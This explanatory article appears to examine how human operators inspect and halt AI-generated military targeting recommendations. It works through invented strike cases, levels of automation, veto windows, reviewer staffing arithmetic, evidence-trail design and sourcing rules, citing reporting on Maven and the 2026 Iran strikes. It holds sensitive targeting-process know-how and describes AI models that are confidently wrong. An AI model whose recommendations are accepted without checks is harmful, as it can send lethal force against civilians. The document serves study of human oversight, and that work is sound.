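# How human operators check the evidence behind a military AI recommendation and stop the action in time

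## What inspecting and halting involve

Armed forces use software to propose targets, warn of incoming attacks and draft intelligence assessments. Each of these outputs is a recommendation, meaning that it proposes an action or states an assessment on which someone may act. Commanders generally keep a person between the recommendation and its effect to guard against the software's mistakes. That person must be able to inspect the recommendation, which means tracing it back to the evidence behind it and judging that evidence, and to halt the action before it takes effect.

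### An invented strike, step by step

The following case is invented. A drone films a two-storey building on the edge of a town for 40 minutes. A receiver on another aircraft picks up three calls from a phone that intelligence officers associate with an enemy commander. An image-recognition model labels two trucks in the yard as military vehicles. A second program matches the calls and the trucks by place and time, classifies the building as a command post and adds it to a list of proposed targets with a score of 0.91. At 14:00 the entry reaches an officer, who must approve or refuse it. An aircraft nearby can drop its bomb at 14:12.

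| Step | What happens | Who can look | Who can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone and receiver record video and calls | Sensor operators, who have the raw material | Nobody yet, since no strike exists |
| Detection | A model labels two trucks | Image analysts, who can compare label and video | The analysts, by rejecting a label |
| Fusion | Software links calls, trucks and building | Only analysts with access to both video and signals | The same analysts, if the software displays the link |
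| Nomination | The building goes on the list | Targeting staff, who see the entry and its attachments | Targeting staff, by striking it off |
| Legal and collateral review | A lawyer and a damage estimator examine the file | Both, as far as the file goes | Either can object, but the commander may overrule them |
| Approval | The officer consents or refuses | The officer, for 12 minutes at most | The officer |
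| Release | The aircrew drop the bomb | The aircrew, who see the building but not the calls | The aircrew, or anyone who can reach them in time |
| Impact | The bomb hits | Damage assessors, afterwards | Nobody |

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. They add that in practice the phases often overlap or feed back into each other.

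More people also handle the file than the table suggests. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting, defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for possible engagement, so a nomination starts a review. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the order as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization, with separate lists for anything with a restriction on attack. Intelligence agencies do the vetting, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. Before they start, the electronic target folder must contain at least an outline of the likely collateral damage and of the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose.

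Less of the evidence remains at each step of this chain. In the invented case, 40 minutes of video become two labels, the labels and the calls become one link, and the officer receives a line of text with a score. Real entries can be about as terse. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of teaching slides, shows one for a headquarters. It gives the weapon, the desired effect, the aim and a restriction to night attack. The figures 250 and 12, next to the collateral damage level, appear to be casualty estimates for day and night, which would explain the restriction. The only evidence listed is "HUMINT/SIGINT", meaning human sources and intercepted signals. This tells an approver what type of intelligence exists, but not what the source claimed or how clear the intercept was. To find out, someone has to open the folder behind the entry, which may well hold the answer.

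The sensor operators and image analysts have seen the most evidence, but they have less authority to stop the strike than the officer, who has seen the least. They can reject a label or raise a doubt, while the officer can refuse the strike outright.

### Seeing without stopping, and stopping without seeing

Suppose that at 14:09, after the officer has approved, an image analyst replays the drone video and realises that the two trucks are water tankers. Her inspection shows that the nomination was wrong, but she cannot halt the action because she has no channel to the aircraft. Her message goes to a shift supervisor, who reads it at 14:15.

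A duty officer in the operations room has the opposite problem. He has a direct line to the aircrew and could call off the attack in seconds, but his screen shows only a red symbol on a map, the score of 0.91 and the word "approved". None of this gives him a reason to intervene, and if he does, he risks a false halt, which means stopping a justified action. If the target is a real command post, it would then go on directing attacks on his own side.

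For the safeguard to work, an armed force has to combine the analyst's knowledge with the duty officer's abort line to the aircrew before 14:12, either in one person or in two people who can talk to each other. A faster line would not help the officer, who lacks grounds for using the one he has, and better video would not help the analyst.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in the invented case is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or summarises information for a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three things such a system may do. It may describe a situation, for instance by filtering reports and flagging some of them. It may predict events such as enemy troop movements. Or it may recommend an action, which includes nominating a target. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention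 once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons operate while a mission is being carried out, but decision-support systems can be used at any phase, from war games that influence overall goals to damage assessment after the strike. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that precautions for autonomous weapons centre on limits set before deployment and ways to override the weapon, while precautions for decision support must centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

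The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is useful, but it describes how a force uses a system more than what the system is. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software directly to fire control, so that the software can cue a weapon for the user. Habsora, a system that Israel has used in Gaza, reportedly recommends targets and leaves formal authorization to a human operator, in a workflow designed to move rapidly from recommendation to attack. Decision support is safer than an autonomous weapon only to the extent that the operator checks the recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon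 when the operator approves passively, with only nominal oversight.

### Approval requirements, veto windows and the scale of automation

A person can have the power to stop an action through either an approval requirement or a veto window. An approval requirement blocks the action unless a person consents, while a veto window lets it go ahead unless a person objects within a set time. An attentive officer with plenty of time might reach the same result under either, but the results differ when the officer is busy, unsure or out of contact. For example, if the radio fails before the officer can respond to a proposed strike on a building, the strike goes ahead under a veto window but not under an approval requirement.

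An approval requirement is not always the safer choice. If the system recommends intercepting an incoming missile and no operator responds, the missile gets through. In choosing between the two arrangements, a force is deciding which mistake it would rather make when nobody responds.

Approval requirements and veto windows both appear on the best-known scale of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels at a time when engineers tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000. In their version, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. Level 5 is an approval requirement, where the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. Level 6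 is a veto window, where the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out automatically. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting. It always informs the human at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and only at its own discretion at level 9, and never does so at level 10.

In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. In the 2000 version, the human has a restricted time to stop it. Veto windows of ten minutes and four seconds both count as level 6, but only the ten-minute window gives the operator enough time to open a file.

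In the 2000 revision, Parasuraman and his co-authors also applied the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This change matters more for targeting, because different parts of one system can sit at different levels. In the invented case, the strike sits at level 5 because the officer has to consent. The fusion program sits at level 7 or above because it linked the calls to the building without anyone's approval. Describing the whole system as "level 5" would therefore understate how automated the inference behind the strike was.

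Shneiderman (2020) objects more broadly that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes more of one mean less of the other. He treats them as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. In targeting, for example, software that automatically pulled up the twenty seconds of video behind each truck label would add automation and also leave the officer better able to refuse.

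Public debate mostly uses fewer terms. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons describes a human as "in the loop" when a person must initiate the weapon's action, "on the loop" when a person may abort it, and "out of the loop" when no human action is involved. By these definitions, an approval requirement puts the officer in the loop and a veto window puts the officer on it. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a conference paper, instead defines a human in the loop as someone directly controlling the system in real time, and a human on the loop as someone supervising it by setting goals and parameters. An officer who approves a list of nominations would be in the loop by the Human Rights Watch definition, but arguably only on the loop by the paper's.

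Even with an agreed definition, "in the loop" and "on the loop" would describe a person's place in a process but not what that person can see, how much time they have, or whether an order to stop will arrive. Both the analyst and the duty officer in the invented case have some claim to be in or on the loop. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "too thin" for this reason. They ask that people be able to trace and contest a system's outputs, and that no output be able to execute itself.

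### Automation bias and the cost of checking

A person with access to the evidence may still not look at it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Experimenters have produced both errors in flight simulators. In the invented case, an officer would make the first error by approving the building because the score is 0.91. The second error is harder to notice. If the software has no record of a clinic next door, the entry does not mention one, and an officer who carefully examines every item in the entry will still not think to look for it. Decision-support systems make this error more likely because they are designed to filter a large body of material down to what seems relevant.

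Failing to check can also be a reasonable response to the time and effort needed to find out whether a recommendation is right. In the invented strike, watching the full video takes 40 minutes. Reading the three call transcripts takes perhaps five, and calling the signals unit to ask how precisely it located the phone takes another five. The total is 50 minutes, and the officer has 12. She can still make a worthwhile check if she knows where the inference is weakest. The five-minute call might reveal that the signals unit can place the phone only to within 300 metres, which is too imprecise to link the calls to this particular building. If the software had attached the location error to the entry, the same check would have taken seconds.

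The effort needed to check a claim also varies with the kind of claim. The Maven Smart System, the American military's main software for this work, flags objects of interest in imagery and other sensor data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and the system makes that quick and straightforward. That is plausible when the claim is that an object is a truck, because an analyst can check it by looking at the picture. An analyst cannot confirm from a single picture that a building is a command post, because that claim rests on several sources and on an inference about what they mean together.

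AI has reduced the work of producing recommendations far more visibly than the work of verifying them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps put Maven to use. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the ultimate goal given in that study, which is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts that in the corps' demonstrations, a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This figure is rough, because 1,000 is a target rate and many tactical decisions are not strikes, but it is far below the 12 minutes that proved tight in the invented case.

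The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses the system and that it supports American operations against Iran. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but whether the person making the final decision also checks the evidence depends on how much of the saved time they are given.

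### What a real check needs

For the officer's approval at 14:00 to be more than a formality, she needs enough time to check the recommendation before the last moment at which an order to stop can still prevent the strike. She also needs access to the sources, including the video, the transcripts and the step that joined them, because a summary of the evidence repeats any error that went into it. Finally, she needs the competence to question the evidence. An officer who has never worked with intercepted signals may not know that a phone's location comes with a margin of error, and so will not ask about it.

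She also needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If she must justify refusals to a superior but not approvals, approving is easier. Finally, her order to stop must reach the aircrew before they release the bomb, over a link that still works, and they must recognise it as an order they have to obey.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. For example, an expert with an hour to check the evidence and access to every source still cannot save the building if her radio does not work.

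## Working out how much time there is

An armed force can work out before an operation whether an officer will have time to check a recommendation. The sum is easy, but somebody has to time real operators at real screens to get honest numbers for it. After a recommendation arrives, the officer must notice it, open the sources, read them and decide. If she decides against the action, she must also send an order to stop, and the order must take effect. The check fits if:

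notice + open + read + decide + send + take effect ≤ time from recommendation to effect

### A 90-second example

In another invented case, a system recommends an attack and carries it out after 90 seconds unless the operator objects. She needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and 8 seconds to decide after reading the evidence. An order to stop takes 12 seconds to reach the weapon and work. The last stop time, the latest moment at which an order to stop can still prevent the effect, is therefore 78 seconds after the recommendation, so her decision window is 78 seconds. Noticing and deciding take 13 seconds, which leaves 65 for the evidence. If she needs 40 seconds to open and read each source, she can check one. If she read a second, her order would take effect 105 seconds after the recommendation, 15 seconds too late.

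A small improvement may not let her check any more sources. A faster link that delivered the order in 2 seconds would give her 75 seconds for the evidence, which is still only enough for one source. Without the faster link, the force could fit two only by cutting the reading time to about 32 seconds a source or making the system wait another 15 seconds. If the recommendation rests on a video, an intercepted call and a location fix, she has to leave two of the three unchecked.

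When an attack needs the operator's approval, her deadline depends instead on how long the target will stay where it is. If she misses the deadline, she loses the target rather than letting an unchecked attack go ahead.

Averages can also make a check look more feasible than it is. The trade site EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers took to take over from an automated car in unhurried conditions, and found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The site concludes that designers should accommodate the whole range instead of the average. If an operator took 25.7 seconds to turn from another task to the alert, she would have about 44 seconds left to check the evidence. One slow-loading video would then prevent her from completing any check.

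### Many recommendations a day

The 90-second case assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. At 1,000 recommendations a day, a new one arrives every 86 seconds on average. If each check takes ten minutes, the day's checks take about 167 hours. Seven reviewers working around the clock without a pause could barely finish them. If checks fill only 70% of their time, leaving the rest for breaks, handovers and quiet spells, the force needs about ten.

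Some forces want to identify well over 1,000 targets a day. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute paper, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000. The table assumes that every check takes ten minutes.

| Recommendations a day | One arrives every | Reviewers, working without pause | Reviewers, at 70% load | People needed for three eight-hour shifts at 70% load |
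|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 | 10 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 29 seconds | 21 | 30 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 35 | 50 | 150 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes ten minutes. Checking the command post in the first invented strike would have taken 50 minutes. If every check took that long, 1,000 recommendations a day would need as many reviewers as 5,000 would at ten minutes each.

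Leaving reviewers idle for 30% of the time keeps the queue short. Recommendations arrive unevenly. When several come close together, some have to wait, and the reviewers can clear the backlog only during a later lull. Reviewers who are busy 99% of the time have almost no lulls, so each backlog is still there when the next one forms. For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average wait as the length of a check multiplied by load/(1 − load). With ten-minute checks, the average wait is 23 minutes at 70% load, 90 minutes at 90% and more than 16 hours at 99%.

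Waits are shorter with a pool of reviewers, but they also rise steeply near full load. The figures below come from a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. They assume that 1,000 recommendations a day arrive at random and that checks vary in length but average ten minutes.

| Reviewers | Load | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | about 3 hours |
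| 8 | 87% | about 6 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | just under 2 minutes |
| 10 | 69% | about 40 seconds |

Seven reviewers can in theory handle the workload, but adding an eighth cuts the average wait from hours to minutes. The wait also uses up part of the decision window. A 40-second wait hardly matters for a building that planners intend to bomb the next day, but it would use up most of the 65 seconds that the operator in the 90-second case had to check the evidence.

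Real arrivals are probably less regular than the formula assumes. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes satellites scanning the area around an enemy base while software turns the images into as many as thousands of potential targets within seconds. If 1,000 arrived at once, ten reviewers would need almost 17 hours to check them. The paper recommends letting busy headquarters pass targets to others that share the same area, which would shorten the wait. With five separate teams of eight, each receiving 1,000 recommendations a day, the average wait would be about six minutes. If the same 40 people shared all 5,000, it would fall to about half a minute. Sharing helps only if the person who picks up a case knows enough about the area to judge it.

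### What the reported figures count

The best-known real-world target counts come from the Maven Smart System and the American strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. These counts are easy to misread because processing a target, approving it and striking it are separate events.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays processing figures from the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. According to CSIS, an unnamed official in Manson's book also described a fivefold gain in speed, but both accounts came through the same reporter, so they do not confirm each other independently. The daily figures are also capacities, so they do not show how many targets were processed on a given day, or how complete a file had to be to count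 as processed.

Manson also says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. CSIS traces that number to the version that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. An officer who spent 40 seconds on each of 179 feeds would need about two hours, though a single recommendation presumably draws on only a few of them.

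Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) cites military fact sheets and statements that put the number of targets struck on the first day at more than 1,000. Tollast and colleagues mention reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The pace then dropped. CENTCOM's total after two days was more than 1,250 targets, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, put the total at nearly 2,000 in just under 100 hours, according to Israel National News. By 28 March it had passed 11,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That averages about 380 a day over 29 days, in line with a CSIS estimate, relayed by Newsmax, that the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 a day after three weeks.

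No count of approvals appears to be public. Officers presumably approved at least as many targets as aircraft and missiles struck, but nobody outside the military can tell how many they refused. The figure of 5,000 targets processed is a capacity, and targets can go unstruck for many reasons, including duplicate entries, low priority and a shortage of weapons, so subtracting the 1,000 struck does not give the number that people rejected.

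Much of the checking could have happened long before the war, so the first day's pace does not show that each target received only 86 seconds of attention. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling the campaign the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets. But early checks go out of date. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* relays a former defence official's view that a school hit in the city of Minab may have been on target lists for years and that the military should have flagged it before the strike.

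Checking each target again shortly before the strike would guard against this, and it would not have taken many people. To spend ten minutes on every target struck in the first day, CENTCOM would have needed about ten reviewers on duty, each busy 70% of the time. It would have needed 18 for the first 12 hours and only four for an average day of the campaign. These figures leave out time spent on targets that reviewers refuse, and qualified analysts are harder to find than troops in general. Even so, the reviewers would have been a small fraction of the more than 50,000 troops that Cooper said were in the operation.

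Reviewers who have ten minutes may still not use them. Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

### Giving hard cases more time

Reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. With 10,000 minutes a day for 1,000 recommendations, the average is ten minutes each, but they could spend 50 minutes on each of the 100 most uncertain or most dangerous cases and about five and a half minutes on each of the other 900. A truck alone in open desert might need less than that, while a suspected command post beside a clinic could take the full 50.

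Lowrance and his co-authors propose software that would sort the cases automatically. For each target, it uses simple rules to combine the image-recognition model's confidence score with the risk tolerance that the commander has set on a dial. If both are low, people must verify the output at every stage. If both are high, the software runs every stage on its own, and a person makes only the final decision to fire. In between, a person steps in whenever the model's confidence or the assessed risk to civilians and friendly troops fails to meet a strict threshold.

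The design uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in a score does not suddenly switch off a human check. In the paper's example, a risk setting of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules then apply with equal weight, and the software averages their results on a scale from 0 (minimum oversight) to 1 (maximum oversight). A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

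This is a sensible way to use scarce time if the confidence score is a good guide to error, but often it may not be. Lowrance and colleagues point out that a model trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes on half-hidden ones in winter. If it makes those mistakes with high confidence, the software directs reviewers away from the cases that need them. The basic version also has no separate input for the number of civilians nearby, although the paper lists likely collateral damage as an input that designers could add.

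Reviewers could fully check a random sample of the high-confidence cases to learn how often the model is confidently wrong. They could also search some raw imagery without prompting from the model, as Lowrance and his co-authors suggest, to find targets it missed. Both checks would use some of the same 10,000 minutes. The final decision can also become a bottleneck, because a target that skips three earlier checks reaches the last officer sooner and with less human review. The paper's solution is to let several officers make that decision.

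How much a force rations checking in this way depends partly on policy. Tollast and colleagues quote slides from the British body responsible for targeting that list "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. Under such a principle, whoever writes the rule for exceptions decides how much checking people do.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that the law give a person at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement it authorises. The proposal appears in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik.

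The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people and platforms such as ships and vehicles. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming munitions, because some of these systems have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could waive it for operational need. The armed services could also require more time, for instance where many civilians live nearby or the type of target is ambiguous.

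Viteznik bases the five-second figure on two lines of research. In studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars, people needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation and gained little after about seven. Five seconds is midway between these. For an upper limit, she cites research on combat identification (telling friend from foe), in which delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. She also cites a 2003 case in which a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds before their missile hit a British Tornado jet.

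The article does not name its driving studies, but other published work gives similar figures. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports a laboratory study of the question. Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Lu, Happee and de Winter later summarised research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain it, which matches ARI's upper figure.

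Another study suggests that five seconds is too short even for driving. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers kept control throughout, while others took it back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Drivers who kept control detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had only four seconds. Drivers who took back control needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had kept it.

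A bigger difficulty is that regaining control of a car is a different task from verifying a target. A driver who looks up can see most of what she needs, and she has practised reading the road for years. An officer looking at a proposed target sees a claim about something elsewhere. To find out whether an intercepted call came from a particular building, she has to open a file or ask someone. If each source takes 40 seconds to check, in five seconds she gets an eighth of the way through the first one, and the operator in the 90-second case spent her first five seconds noticing the alert.

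The combat-identification finding does not support an upper limit on thinking time either, because the research, according to ARI's description, concerned delays in position data. People were working with out-of-date locations, but an officer can spend 30 seconds checking a recommendation while the positions on her screen keep updating. The finding is a reason to keep the data fresh.

The Tornado case may be evidence against a five-second minimum, because a trained crew failed with a window that could have been longer than that. ARI accepts that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the incident, and claims only that a minimum could make a fix possible.

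ARI opens with an invented example of the same problem. A naval officer has time to read a 94% confidence score for an attack craft but not to ask whether the intercepted signal came from that vessel, and a five-second pause would not let her find out.

The five-second rule would prevent a machine from firing the instant it makes a recommendation, and an alert operator might catch a gross error, such as a target marked in the wrong place. But a force could also cite the logged pause as proof that somebody had checked the target. Five seconds is the least time an operator needs to react to a screen, and it is far too short to verify a target.

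Deriving the minimum from the task would make more sense. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes a "time test", in which reviewers set realistic standards for how long a person needs to make a meaningful legal assessment. Adding the times for each step, as before, would give the figure. If an operator must read two sources at 40 seconds each, and noticing, deciding and stopping take another 25 seconds, the minimum is 105 seconds. A force could measure those times for each type of target and add a margin for slower operators.

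### Speed as a military advantage

Many officers would object that a delay of 105 seconds, let alone ten minutes, can lose the target and perhaps the battle. Lowrance and his co-authors expect US forces in a war against a major power to face thousands of targets a day, which they would have to hit before the enemy could target them. Planners usually prepare deliberate targets 24 to 96 hours ahead, so a vehicle has probably moved by the time of the strike. Forces would therefore have to treat more targets as dynamic, meaning targets that appear during the operation. In an emergency, such as when a unit is about to be overrun, a commander may reasonably accept more mistakes to fire sooner.

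A slower force could also lose its advantage over a faster enemy. ARI concedes that even five seconds would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that attack at machine speed. This is in tension with the group's own April 2026 report, *Hands on the Trigger*, which, as ARI summarises it, found that human control need not sacrifice tactical speed. Several practitioners told Tollast and his co-authors that adversaries do not feel bound by legal and ethical safeguards, so slowing down to observe those safeguards creates an unacceptable risk. According to Newsmax, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that a system that cuts the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

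These arguments are strong for fleeting targets and weak for fixed ones. A system might recommend strikes on 100 mobile missile launchers and be wrong about five of them. A ten-minute check prevents four of the five wrongful strikes, but meanwhile 19 of the 95 real launchers drive away, and each may fire at someone. Commanders could reasonably disagree about whether the check is worth it. If the 100 targets are buildings, the same check prevents four wrongful strikes and no real targets get away.

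The Iran campaign included both kinds. Cooper described pilots "finding and eliminating targets in real time" (Minot Daily News, 2026), and Manson suggests in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that many targets would have been on the move. CENTCOM's list of target types also includes headquarters buildings, command centres and intelligence sites. No public figures show how the strikes divided between fixed and moving targets. The general's description of years of planning, together with the large first-day total, suggests that many of the early strikes were not urgent in themselves. Planners might still want to hit a fixed headquarters at a set time, before its staff leave or in step with other attacks, but they know that time in advance and can schedule the check before it.

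Acting quickly can also hurt a force. Tollast and colleagues warn that an enemy may broadcast false radio or radar signals to draw fire, and that confirming such a target often requires a second sensor. Attacking at once would waste ammunition on a decoy. They also reject a British planning principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", because safeguards add steps that take time. A force that wants these safeguards has to accept some delay or pay for more reviewers.

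Automation can free some of the time needed to check evidence. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such software his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In an hour's work, that is about 58 minutes of gathering and two of analysis. If software cut the gathering to three minutes, an analyst could spend 20 minutes on the evidence, ten times as long as before, and still finish in 23 minutes instead of 60.

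## Tracing a recommendation to its sources

An analyst who has 20 minutes to check the evidence needs an evidence trail to find it. This trail consists of the recorded links from a recommendation back through each processing step to the original sensor data or report. In the invented strike on the two-storey building, the trail starts at the entry on the target list. It leads to the record in which software joined three phone calls to two trucks, then to the calls and the truck labels, and finally to the audio and the drone video. If a link is missing, she has to take everything beyond it on trust.

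### From the target list back to the video

The entry's rank and score on the list can change without any new evidence. If the staff decide that command posts matter more this week, the building might rise from 40th place to third. An officer who sees the jump could easily assume new intelligence has come in. She can rule out new intelligence only if the entry shows the version of the ranking software, the settings and the underlying record that produced it.

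The fused record should list every item that went into it, the rule that joined them, and each item's margin of error. The phone's location is accurate only to within 300 metres, an area of about 28 hectares, so at ten buildings a hectare the phone could have been in any of about 280 buildings. If the fused record reads only "phone at building", the officer has no way of knowing that the location was uncertain.

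The truck labels come next, and each should point to the exact video frames and give the time of collection, the model's version and its confidence. A confidence score means little without a record of how often the model is right when it gives that score. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence score was 90%.

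The conditions in which a model is used matter as much as its version. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and runs Maven's image recognition. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives that Maven has helped to achieve. Both accounts could be true of different models on different days, so the officer needs to know which model labelled her trucks and in what weather.

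| Link | What the system should store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked target | Rank, score, software version, settings, pointer to the fused record | A change of settings looks like new evidence |
| Fused record | Identifier and margin of error of every item, the rule that joined them, any manual merging or splitting | A phone somewhere in the district becomes a phone in the building |
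| Detection or report | Model version or reporting unit, confidence, time of collection, analysts' edits | An old or corrected label looks like a fresh one |
| Video, image or intercept | The original file, with sensor, place and time of collection | Nobody can check whether the label was right |

The trail should also record human edits. If an analyst changes "truck" to "military truck", the next reader may think the model made the distinction. The system should keep the old label, the new one, the analyst's name and the time of the change. Wei and Shu would also log the prompts users typed, the rules the software triggered and the outcome of the action. Their reason for recording the model's version is that a commercial supplier can update the model at any time, and even an improvement may change the kinds of mistake it makes. An investigator who reruns last month's case on this month's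 model may get a different answer and learn nothing about the original one.

### What breaks the trail

Secrecy is the most common reason an officer cannot follow an existing link to a source. Her clearance may cover the drone video but not the intercepts, so she can see that signals intelligence supports the nomination but cannot read it. Someone with the right clearance can check it for her, but she has to know whom to call, and the call takes some of the time she has to decide. That person may also be unable to tell her more than "it holds up", so she would still have to trust a summary.

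Video takes up a lot of storage, so a force may keep the labels and delete the footage. At five megabits a second, 40 minutes of video take up 1.5 gigabytes, so 1,000 recommendations a day would need 1.5 terabytes. Keeping only the 20 seconds around each of two labels would cut that to about 25 gigabytes. An officer could use these clips to check the labels, but because the model's labels determine which footage is kept, the clips leave out whatever the model failed to detect. If children walked into the yard in minute 31, when no truck was in view, the clips would not show them.

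Software that merges records can mistakenly combine records of different people or places. It may treat two men with similar names as one commander, or list two neighbouring buildings as one. The merged record then looks better supported than either original because it contains the evidence for both. To undo the mistake, an analyst needs the separate records from before the merge.

The hardest fault to see is one source counted twice. Suppose the officer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the building is a command post. She then reads an intercept that is four times as likely to turn up if it is one as if it is not, which raises the chance to 50%. If a second agency has rewritten the same intercept in its own report, and the software treats the two reports as separate, the chance rises to 80%. A third version raises it to 94%. The three reports look like strong confirmation, although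 nobody has learned anything since the first. The officer can discount the repeats only if every report carries the identifier of the original intercept.

### The American rules on sourcing

American intelligence agencies have had rules for some of this for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, published Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which sets out how analysts must cite their evidence. The Federation of American Scientists dates the directive to 22 January 2015.

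Under Directive 206, an analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote gives the organisation that produced the information, an identifier for finding it, its date and its classification. It should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form, to guard against the double counting described above. Analysts must also describe a source's quality where it affects a judgement. The description can cover possible deception, the source's access and motives, and the technical details of collection.

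Analysts must also describe a source when the information in it is much older than the source itself. For example, a 2025 report may repeat an observation from 2012. A reader who sees only the report's date would think the observation was recent.

In the invented strike, Directive 206 would give the officer something like "Signals unit report, intercepted at 13:10 today, phone located to within 300 metres, speaker identified in one of three calls." This is far more useful than "HUMINT/SIGINT" and takes her seconds to read. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones truly corroborate each other.

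Analysts may omit details that would raise the classification of the endnote, but they must leave enough for a reader to find the source in a system she has permission to use. For sources that may vanish, such as a web page or a phone conversation, the agency must keep a record for at least a year.

These rules have two large gaps for targeting. They cover only the types of product the agencies have designated, so a list of targets that software generates for a military unit may fall outside them. And when analysts cannot include the sources in time, for instance because of a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, they may send out the product without them and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That can help a later investigation, but it is too late for the officer, who had 12 minutes.

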